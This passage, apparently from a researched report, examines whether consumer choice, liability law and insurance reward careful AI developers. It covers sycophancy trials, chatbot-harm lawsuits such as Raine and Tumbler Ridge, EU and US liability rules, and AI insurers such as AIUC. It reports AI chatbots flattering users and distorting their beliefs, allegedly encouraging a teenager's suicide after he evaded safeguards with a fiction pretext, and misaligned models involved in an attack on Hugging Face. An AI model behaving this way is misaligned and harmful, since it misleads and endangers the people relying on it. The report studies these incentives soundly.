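Experiments with real purchases are more encouraging about privacy. Tsai, Egelman, Cranor and Acquisti (2011) gave people money to buy goods costing about $15 from online shops, and showed some of them a simple privacy rating beside each shop in the search results. Those who saw the ratings tended to choose shops with better privacy, and paid about 60 cents (4%) more to do so. The information had to be easy to see when people were choosing a shop. Chatbot users see no comparable rating when they choose between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

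Anthropic has marketed Claude as free of advertisements. In February 2026 it ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked advertisements in chatbots and promised to keep them out of Claude. Claude's daily users rose by 11% afterwards, according to BNP Paribas figures reported by CNBC, while ChatGPT, which also advertised during the game, gained 2.7%. Claude started from a much smaller base, and the commercials were funny and widely discussed, so the promise itself may explain only part of the difference.

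Claude rose again after the Pentagon dispute, topping Apple's App Store. Both times, Anthropic had a simple way to present itself as the more principled company, and people responded without having to test anything. A technical improvement, such as a model that resists pressure to change a correct answer, is much harder to advertise. A careful developer may therefore earn more from consumers for a visible promise than for the work that makes its models safer.

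Parents and schools are a more natural market for cautious AI, because they choose products for somebody else. A parent doesn't enjoy the flattery a chatbot gives a teenager, and has good reason to worry about its effects. The demand could be large, since 12% of American teenagers already turn to chatbots for personal support, according to figures cited by Ibrahim and colleagues. Parents could also use published tests. The New Republic describes a March 2026 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which Claude was one of two chatbots out of ten that consistently refused to help plan violent attacks, and the only one that tried to dissuade the user.

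But Anthropic has required Claude's users to be at least 18, so it has had little to sell to the parents who might value that result most. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. The controls were free, so they could attract families but didn't let OpenAI charge more. Teenagers can also open a free account without asking anyone, which weakens their parents' power as buyers.

American law requires schools to protect pupils' data, and developers offer schools product versions with stronger privacy terms. Meeting these terms is an entry requirement, like passing a bank's security questionnaire. Several large developers can meet them, and some have given schools or teachers free access to win future customers. We lack evidence that schools pay more for a chatbot that is honest with pupils.

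### Do honest models keep their users longer?

Customers might like a flattering chatbot at first but stop using it later. Kirk and colleagues tested something close to this. They altered an open model to create versions that behaved like a friend to varying degrees, for example by joking, claiming feelings and sharing details about themselves. Each of the 2,028 adults from the survey then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

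In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the friendlier versions less engaging and the colder ones more so. If the gap had kept closing at the same speed, it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ between the versions, at the start or later.

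People also liked moderate friendliness best and reacted less well to the most intense version. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings like those developers use in training overstate how much people will like this behaviour in the long run. A developer that trained on ratings given after a month instead of immediately might build a plainer model and lose little.

However, people can keep returning to something they enjoy less. Participants who used the friendlier versions felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. A company that earns money from each visit could profit from such attachment even as its users enjoyed the product less.

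Agreement may also keep its appeal longer than friendliness does. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. Those with the agreeable version felt more understood from the start than those with the neutral version, and the gap widened over time. They also rated the conversations as more helpful throughout. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family, and were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives.

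Neither trial measured retention properly, because the researchers scheduled the conversations. Ratings from people who use a chatbot by choice come closer to measuring it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from December 2025 for cases where the AI might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. These conversations received more thumbs-up ratings than average. In some categories, though, ratings fell below average when there were signs that the person had acted on the advice, which is consistent with people learning from bad outcomes.

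The study found these signs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. People who regret following a chatbot's advice often don't return to tell it, so neither the developer nor researchers learn of the failure. And someone who has come to believe something false may still approve of the chatbot that encouraged the belief.

How much longer an honest model would need to keep its users depends on how many it loses at the start. If a product gains n users a month and keeps a share r of its existing users from one month to the next, its number of users settles at

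n / (1 − r).

Suppose a flattering chatbot gains 60,000 new users a month and keeps 88% of its existing ones, while an honest one gains 40,000 and keeps 92%. Both level off at 500,000 users, so four percentage points of monthly retention make up for gaining a third fewer new users. No public data show whether honest models retain users that much better. A developer could find out by giving randomly chosen users a less sycophantic version for a year, instead of the few days or weeks of an ordinary A/B test.

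### Why consumers differ from companies

In a company, the person who chooses an AI system often doesn't talk to it, and other people check the results. A manager who buys a customer-service agent gains nothing from its compliments and sees a report of its errors. At home, the same person chooses the chatbot, enjoys its approval, follows its advice and judges whether it was good.

Suppose honest advice prevents a $100 loss in one conversation out of ten, making it worth $10 per conversation on average, and a user values the pleasure of agreement at $2. A user who traces every such loss to the chatbot's advice will choose honesty. One who traces only one in ten will value honesty at $1 and choose flattery, at a net cost of $8 per conversation. A company that traces half of the losses would value honesty at $5 and choose it, even if its staff also valued agreement at $2.

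The difference depends on the task as much as on the buyer. About 8% of the Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those on software development. A programmer who uses Claude at home soon finds out if it has praised code that doesn't run. Software made up about 40% of use, so many of Claude's consumers have reason to want the same reliability that businesses pay for.

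Consumer preferences can still affect business sales when employees push their company to buy Claude. An employee may like Claude because it solved a difficult problem, or because it took their side in a quarrel with a colleague. A company that buys Claude for its staff can test whether Claude's code works, but it will rarely check whether Claude tells managers when their plans are bad.

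## Does legal liability make carelessness expensive?

Most customers kept buying AI after the 2026 incidents, but people harmed by an AI system can still sue its developer for damages. A developer that expects to lose more in lawsuits and fines than it would spend on being careful has a financial reason to be careful, even when no customer asks for it.

The incentive that liability gives developers to be careful depends heavily on how often victims win compensation. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 100 people a year, each of whom loses $5m, and 10% of them recover the full amount. The developer pays $50m for $500m of harm, so lawsuits give it a reason to spend at most $50m on preventing that harm. Awarding each successful claimant $50m would restore the full incentive by making the developer pay $500m. American courts can add punitive damages, but they usually reserve them for conduct worse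 than ordinary carelessness.

### What a claimant has to prove

| Legal route | What the claimant must prove | Main obstacle in AI cases |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the victim a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm | Courts haven't settled what a reasonable AI developer would do |
| Product liability | A product had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning, and this caused the harm | A court may decide that a chatbot is a service |
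| Contract | The developer broke a promise to its customer, who lost money as a result | The contract may promise little and cap the damages |
| Regulator's penalty | The company broke a particular law, often without proof that this hurt anyone | The regulator has to discover the breach and choose to act |

A developer that took reasonable care can defeat a negligence claim even if its model did harm, so negligence law offers little reward for doing more. The main benefit of extra care is a margin of safety in case a court sets a higher standard than the developer expected. Product liability depends on the product instead of the company's conduct, so extra care helps only if it makes the product safer or its warnings clearer.

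Causation is hard to prove when a chatbot is one of many influences on a person's life, and some courts also limit which injuries count. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, cites a New York federal court that dismissed claims of gambling addiction because state law required a physical injury.

### The suits over chatbot harm

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot and died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims of defective design and inadequate warning proceed. The defendants agreed to settle her case and four others in January 2026 (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). They didn't disclose the terms, so other developers can't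 tell how much the alleged carelessness cost.

Lawyers disagree about what the Florida ruling decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the judge found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq says she left the question open. She treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design, but only at an early stage of the case. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

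The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging in Raine v. OpenAI that ChatGPT had given their son information about suicide methods. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter by Orlins that is sympathetic to the family, reports that OpenAI argued he had broken its terms of service, evaded its safeguards by claiming to be writing a story, and received more than 100 referrals to crisis services. If the court accepts that defence, developers could avoid some liability by writing rules that they know many teenagers will break.

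A San Francisco court is handling Raine with 11 other cases. In four of the first eight, claimants relied on a California law against deliberately encouraging suicide, according to Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A court can presume that a company was negligent if it broke a safety law of this kind. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a claim about physical health, in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

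The suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, test whether a developer must pay for harm to third parties. In February 2026 a ChatGPT user killed eight people, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed the user's account in June 2025 after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but didn't tell the police. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports that, according to the claimants, two employees thought the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case fell below its threshold for doing so.

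These claims could put careful developers at a disadvantage. OpenAI's monitoring created the evidence that it knew about a risk, whereas a company that never looked could more easily say it knew nothing. If courts punish companies for knowing about a risk but not for failing to look for it, developers will have a reason to monitor less.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. It argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product. It also points out that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI makes a similar argument about whether ChatGPT is a product in suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

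| Case | Main allegation | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide | The parties agreed to settle in January |
| Raine v. OpenAI and related cases | ChatGPT encouraged suicide or delusions | Pending together in San Francisco |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | OpenAI should have warned the police | OpenAI seeks dismissal, and a hearing on moving the case to Canada is due on 17 December |
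| Florida State University suits | ChatGPT helped a gunman | OpenAI seeks dismissal of the amended claims |
| Suits by nine US states | OpenAI misled users about safety and harmed children | Pending in separate state courts |

Lawsuits can change products before any court reaches a verdict. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations about 13 months after Garcia sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the Raines sued, and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Politicians and child-safety groups were pressing both companies at the same time, so the suits may be only part of the reason for these changes.

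A claimant with more money may get faster results. Disney sent Character.AI a legal demand in September 2025 over chatbots that imitated Disney characters, and Character.AI removed them without a lawsuit. But deleting some chatbots is also much easier than making every conversation safe for a teenager.

### Claims that followed the 2026 incidents

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite OpenAI's admissions about the attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

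The states want penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm. They also want the court to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Such an order would cover research risks that customers can't see. But no court has yet upheld the allegations, and a judge may be reluctant to supervise AI research under a consumer protection law.

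OpenAI says it has safeguards for children and will keep improving them. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that the company was reviewing other misaligned models and had found nothing comparable to the July attack.

Penalties can add up quickly because states often impose them for each violation. Arizona's consumer fraud law allows up to $10,000 per wilful violation, so 100,000 of them could cost a company $1bn. The total would depend on whether the court counted each advertisement, each user or each conversation as a violation.

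Laws against misleading customers can make safety claims more credible. The states' evidence includes OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. If breaking such a promise is expensive, careless developers have more reason to avoid making it, so customers have more reason to believe the companies that do. Customers can rely much less on a vague promise to take safety seriously, because a court can't easily find it false.

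### When the company using the AI pays

In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the company that deployed a chatbot had to pay for the chatbot's mistake. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline's rules didn't allow this. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The case did not include a claim by Moffatt against the company that made the chatbot's software.

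A business in this position could try to recover its loss from the model's developer, but the contract usually makes this difficult. Developers commonly supply their models "as is", without promising accurate answers, and limit damages to what the customer paid over the past year. OpenAI's consumer terms limit its liability to the greater of $100 and the past year's payments. If a business pays $200,000 a year for a model and an error costs it $5m, a cap of one year's fees would limit the developer's payment to 4% of the loss.

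These clauses bind the customer but not third parties whom the model harms, so the families in Tumbler Ridge can sue OpenAI regardless of its terms of service. Caps therefore protect developers best against claims by their own business customers, the group most able to demand reliability.

A developer could show that it is careful by accepting a higher liability cap. Suppose a customer will pay an extra $20,000 a year for $5m of cover against a particular failure. A careful developer with a 0.1% yearly chance of that failure expects to pay out $5,000, so it gains $15,000. A careless one with a 1% chance expects to pay out $50,000, so it would lose $30,000 by making the same offer. That makes the offer better evidence of care than a marketing slogan, which a careless developer could easily copy.

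Some AI developers already protect customers against copyright claims. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend paying customers who were sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output, provided they used its built-in filters. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have made comparable promises to business customers. Developers cover copyright claims more readily than wrong answers, probably in part because they control their own training data and filters, while a wrong answer may have more to do with how the customer used the model.

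### Who should pay for a hallucination?

If a professional relies on a false answer and somebody else suffers, the law could make either the professional or the developer pay. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) model this choice in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. A user, such as an engineer, receives a recommendation from an AI system and can pay to check it. If the AI is hallucinating, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable, but the user can't see how much it spent.

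Suppose an engineer gains $10,000 by going ahead with a design, but 30% of designs are flawed, and a flawed design does $100,000 of damage to other people. The AI is reliable 80% of the time, and the engineer's checks catch half of its hallucinations. The engineer abandons the design when a check reveals a hallucination.

| Results per 100 designs | Engineer trusts the AI | Engineer checks it |
|---|---|---|
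| Designs that go ahead | 66 | 61 |
| Flawed designs that go ahead | 3 | 1.5 |
| Engineer's gain | $660,000 | $610,000 |
| Damage to other people | $300,000 | $150,000 |

An engineer who is liable for the damage will pay up to $1,000 per design for checks, because checking prevents $1,500 of damage but gives up $500 of gains. If the developer is liable instead, the engineer loses $500 per design by checking, even if the checks are free. Free checks could still be worthwhile for the engineer, but only if each flawed design did more than about $33,000 of harm to the engineer's reputation.

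The developer has the opposite incentive. If nobody checked the designs, raising the AI's reliability from 80% to 90% would prevent 1.5 flawed designs in every 100, or an average of $1,500 of damage per design. A liable developer would save that money, but if only the engineer is liable, the developer saves nothing and can't charge more for an improvement the engineer can't see.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that users should be liable only when it is essential to get them to check. Once the underlying technology is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary, they favour making developers liable, because this encourages further improvement. The best rule may therefore change as AI gets better. In Tsoy's model, moving liability between firms and their AI provider changes nothing, but the model assumes that firms know how much safety training the provider has done before they agree a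 price.

Better AI can also make users careless. At 95% reliability, checking a design is worth $250 to a liable engineer, so an engineer whose checks cost $400 each would stop. De Chiara and colleagues find that progress in AI can discourage checking even when it would still be worthwhile for society. Similarly, a developer whose customers get better at catching errors may have less reason to prevent them.

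They also consider making the developer liable unless the user failed to check. This would encourage both sides to be careful and leave little need to make users solely liable. But a court would have to establish whether the user really checked, which could be hard if, for example, a doctor spent ten seconds reading an AI's diagnosis before clicking "approve".

### New liability laws in Europe and America

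The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Each member state has to pass laws applying it to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was negligent.

The directive also makes these things easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when the product is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, if the claimant shows that a defect is likely. If a faulty model makes another company's product defective, both companies can be liable, and neither can use its terms of service to escape a victim's claim.

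Only individuals can claim, and they can do so for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. A bank that loses money because an AI agent misquotes interest rates would still have to rely on its contract to recover the loss. A developer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence could matter a great deal for new kinds of model behaviour, though countries may restrict it.

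Models already on the market stay under the old rules unless their makers substantially change them. But if customers keep moving to new models as quickly as they have been, the new directive should cover most use within a year or so.

The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. It would have helped people bring negligence claims by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product liability rules, such as those over discrimination by a hiring system, therefore still depend largely on each country's law.

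One bill in the US Congress would increase AI developers' liability, and another would reduce it. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some suits over errors by professionals who use their AI, if the developers published information about how their models work. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027.

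States have moved faster. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, which could matter in a case about a rogue agent. Another California law sets safety rules for companion chatbots and lets people harmed by a breach claim at least $1,000 per violation. Companies are lobbying over such laws, and McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that they want the rules to exempt some of their key products.

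Fixed damages can make a breach expensive even when each victim's loss is small or hard to measure. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a suit over pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. American copyright law sets a minimum payment per work, so the authors didn't have to prove how much they had lost. The settlement equaled about a third of Anthropic's revenue that year.

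### Harm larger than the company

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay the full damages a court might award. Suppose a developer worth $400bn has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that does $5tn of harm. The expected harm is $5bn, but the developer can lose only the $400bn it is worth, so its expected loss is $400m. It therefore has a financial reason to spend at most $400m to eliminate the risk, which is 8% of the $5bn that would be justified.

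The company also gains nothing financially from making the disaster smaller, unless it can bring the damage below its own value. Reducing the harm from $5tn to $1tn would save society $4bn in expectation, but the developer would go bankrupt either way. Its executives would have other reasons to prevent a disaster that might kill them too, but a court can't add to those reasons by threatening damages the company couldn't pay.

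Character.AI, a much smaller case, shows how little money can be left for claimants. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and hopes the process will resolve the private suits and government investigations against it, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. It listed assets and liabilities of $50m to $100m each. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that in December the company announced plans to sell its app and business for $24.7m in cash and to license technology to Disney for $20m. Both deals still needed a judge's approval.

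Besides facing lawsuits, the company was losing $8m to $9m a month, largely because of computing and staff costs, so the cash from both sales would cover only about five months of losses. The victims may have to share what remains with other creditors, and bankruptcy courts often let a buyer take over a business free of most old claims.

Much more money had passed through the company earlier. In 2024 Google paid $2.7bn in the deal that brought Character.AI's founders back to Google, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. That is about 60 times the cash from the two planned sales. Garcia sued weeks after the founders left. She and the other families also sued Google, which could pay, but a small developer won't always have a rich partner that victims can sue.

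One remedy is to make developers pay more for smaller accidents that reveal a much larger danger. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In the example of the $400bn developer, ordinary damages would not cover $4.6bn of the expected harm. If the same carelessness also had a 10% chance of causing a minor accident, punitive damages of $46bn for that accident would make up the difference, and the company could afford to pay.

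American courts are unlikely to award so much under current law. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so an accident that did $50m of harm would normally lead to less than $500m in punitive damages. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

Governments can instead fine a company for dangerous conduct before it causes a disaster, or require it to carry insurance. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models that break its rules. A developer with $50bn of revenue could be fined up to $1.5bn. That fine would need at least a 27% chance of being imposed to deter carelessness as strongly as the threat of bankruptcy, which costs the company in the example $400m.

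## Do insurers charge careless AI developers and users more?

A company that fears a large court award can buy insurance, and the price could give it a reason to be careful. If insurers charge careless companies more, those companies pay every year for the risk of a lawsuit that might be ten years away. At least one specialist, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), says it offers better terms for safer AI systems, but there are no published figures showing how much better. Most insurance that covers AI losses today is in ordinary business policies that don't mention AI.

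### How a premium could reward care

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a firm's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10m loss, and monitoring that costs $80,000 a year would halve that chance. The monitoring would prevent $100,000 of losses a year on average, but the insurer may save that money instead of the firm.

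| The firm's insurance | What monitoring saves the firm | Does monitoring pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | Yes |
| Full cover at a fixed price | Nothing | No |
| Fixed price, but the firm pays the first $1m of any loss | $10,000 | No |
| Full cover, priced according to risk | $100,000 | Yes |

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists other ways insurers can discourage carelessness: monitoring customers, requiring safety practices, refusing to insure, and rejecting claims from customers who broke the policy's terms. All of these depend on knowing what the customer does. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers can't see which models their customers run, how they govern them, or whether the safeguards they describe exist.

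An insurer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones has the same problem as Akerlof's car buyers. Suppose the careful half of firms have a 1% chance of a $10m loss and the other half have a 3% chance. If the insurer charges every firm the average expected loss of $200,000, careful firms pay twice their own expected loss. If those firms drop their cover, the remaining customers cost the insurer an average of $300,000 each, and it has to raise the price.

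Some insurers now ask for evidence before they agree a price. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich discusses requests for records of bias tests, evaluation results and rules on human supervision. If the policy incorporates the customer's answers, an insurer may later use a false answer to deny a claim. Because exaggeration is risky, these answers should be more reliable than claims in a sales brochure.

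### What insurers sell now

The German reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy that covers errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50m, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times. Insurers offering such policies often use simulations to estimate how often the AI will make mistakes, so they have to test the technology before they can set a price.

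Armilla sells AI policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace. In February 2026, Chaucer and Armilla (2026) announced a joint package that offers at least $25m of AI liability cover per organisation. Armilla's part covers wrong answers, poor performance and harmful actions by AI agents when no cyberattack is involved. Chaucer's part covers cyberattacks and technology failures, and the two companies agreed in advance how to divide claims that involve both parts.

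The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells cover to companies that make AI agents, so that those companies can protect their own customers. The price and availability of cover depend on the results of AIUC's audits, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* gives AIUC's claimed coverage limit as $50m. Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, leads the company, and the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann is among its investors.

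Those audits use AIUC-1, the company's own standard for AI agents. Unlike the management certificates that many developers hold, it involves testing how the product behaves. The process works as follows:

1. The maker chooses which agent to certify.
2. AIUC tests the agent against thousands of simulated failures and attacks.
3. An outside auditor collects evidence about the company's controls.
4. AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate, and insurers can use the results to set terms.
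5. AIUC repeats the technical tests every three months.

Schellman became the first approved auditor in February (Schellman, 2026). After more than 5,000 simulations, the voice AI company ElevenLabs became the first to use an insurance policy based on the standard, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). Neither announcement states the premium, so outsiders can't tell whether a good result saved ElevenLabs a lot of money or only made it eligible for cover.

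AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. If a leniently certified customer's expected losses are $100,000 a year and other insurers bear 95% of them, AIUC's own expected loss is only $5,000 a year, which could be less than it earns from the customer.

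A policy for one version of an AI system may not cover the next. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes policies that cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and others that exclude systems the customer can't explain. If customers change models as often as Anthropic's do, a one-year policy could stop covering the model they use before the year ends.

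### What a certification discount would be worth

If certification cut the rate on $10m of cover from 2% to 1%, a firm's premium would fall from $200,000 to $100,000. Large firms in one survey spent about $7m each on language models in 2025, so the saving would equal about 1.4% of that spending.

If the firm could get this discount only by using a careful developer's model, it would pay that developer up to 1.4% more. The invented developer in the earlier break-even example needed to raise its prices by 3.2%, so the discount would cover less than half of the increase. On $25m of cover, the same rate cut would save the firm $250,000, or about 3.6% of its spending, which would cover the full increase.

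The developer would probably receive much less. If the tests and audit cost the firm $60,000, only $40,000 of the smaller discount would remain. AIUC-1 also certifies an agent, and the company that built the agent may have added its own safeguards to another developer's model. A careful developer benefits only to the extent that its model makes the certificate easier to get or lowers the premium further.

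### Why insurers are excluding AI

Many other insurers have prepared to stop covering AI losses at any price. Verisk, whose ISO division writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each one removes from a business's general liability cover:

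| Form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

Verisk's exclusion forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition covers both a hospital's carefully tested assistant and a careless company's chatbot. If an insurer attaches the exclusion to both policies, the only reason it gives either organization to be careful is that each would now pay for its own accidents.

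W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has gone further with what it calls an absolute exclusion, which applies to policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and managers of employee benefits. It excludes claims over the use or development of AI, including claims over a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, Bloomberg Law reports. But a filing only permits an insurer to use an exclusion. AIG told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. A company spokesman has since said AIG adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were using them, and Bloomberg Law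 describes the rollout so far as limited.

Customers may also resist AI exclusions. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer did so. Marsh earns money by arranging cover, but its threat matters because it advises so many buyers.

Erin Kenneally, whose company sells AI risk data to insurers, thinks insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports her claim that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. If she is right, insurers that judge AI users by their ordinary cybersecurity will often reward the wrong precautions. She has a commercial interest in insurers believing this.

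More than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent", according to the broker Aon, meaning that policies neither explicitly include nor exclude it. A careless company with silent cover may pay no more for it than a careful one. AI exclusions could eventually change this by pushing companies toward specialist insurers that test the companies' systems, provided the companies buy new cover instead of going without.

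### What the largest developers can buy

OpenAI had obtained up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Semafor notes that sources disputed the figure. Even $300m would have covered a fifth of the $1.5bn that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a settlement that year. Anthropic used some of its own funds for that settlement.

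OpenAI also considered insuring itself, either by setting aside investors' money or by creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek account of the same report, adds that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for risks such as cyberattacks. A captive can help a company organise its savings, but it puts little outside pressure on the company to be careful. If OpenAI's captive charged it an extra $50m for carelessness, the money would stay within the group.

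Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic also said it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but can't find it.

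Insurers worry most about many customers suffering losses at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company, but not thousands of claims caused by the failure of a widely used model. Suppose an insurer provides $10m of cover to each of 1,000 firms, and each firm has a 1% chance of losing the full amount in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100m a year, and pays $200m or more in only about one year in 300. If all the firms rely on one model that has a 1% chance of failing everywhere in a year, the insurer still pays $100m a year on average, but this consists of nothing in most years and $10bn in a year when the model fails.

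If a careful developer's model becomes the most popular, an insurer might offer better terms to firms that use a slightly less reliable one, because too many of the insurer's other customers already depend on the popular model.

Releasing a model cautiously can also make insurance harder to price. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to vetted partners because it can find and exploit software flaws. In a report, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re asks how insurers can price the risk of models that outsiders can't examine, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). Anthropic could partly solve this by giving insurers or their testers private access, as it already does with some evaluators.

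### Can insurers act as private regulators?

Legal scholars have debated for years whether insurers make their customers safer. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers with regulators because both assess dangers, decide which precautions are worthwhile and monitor behaviour. Trout draws on their work for examples of insurers that enforced safety codes, inspected companies, paid for research and lobbied for stricter laws.

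In *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), AIUC's founders apply this idea to AI by proposing to combine insurance with standards and audits. Standards would tell companies which precautions to take, audits would check them, and insurers could lose money if either was too weak. This approach could adapt faster than legislation because an insurer can change its requirements when a policy is renewed.

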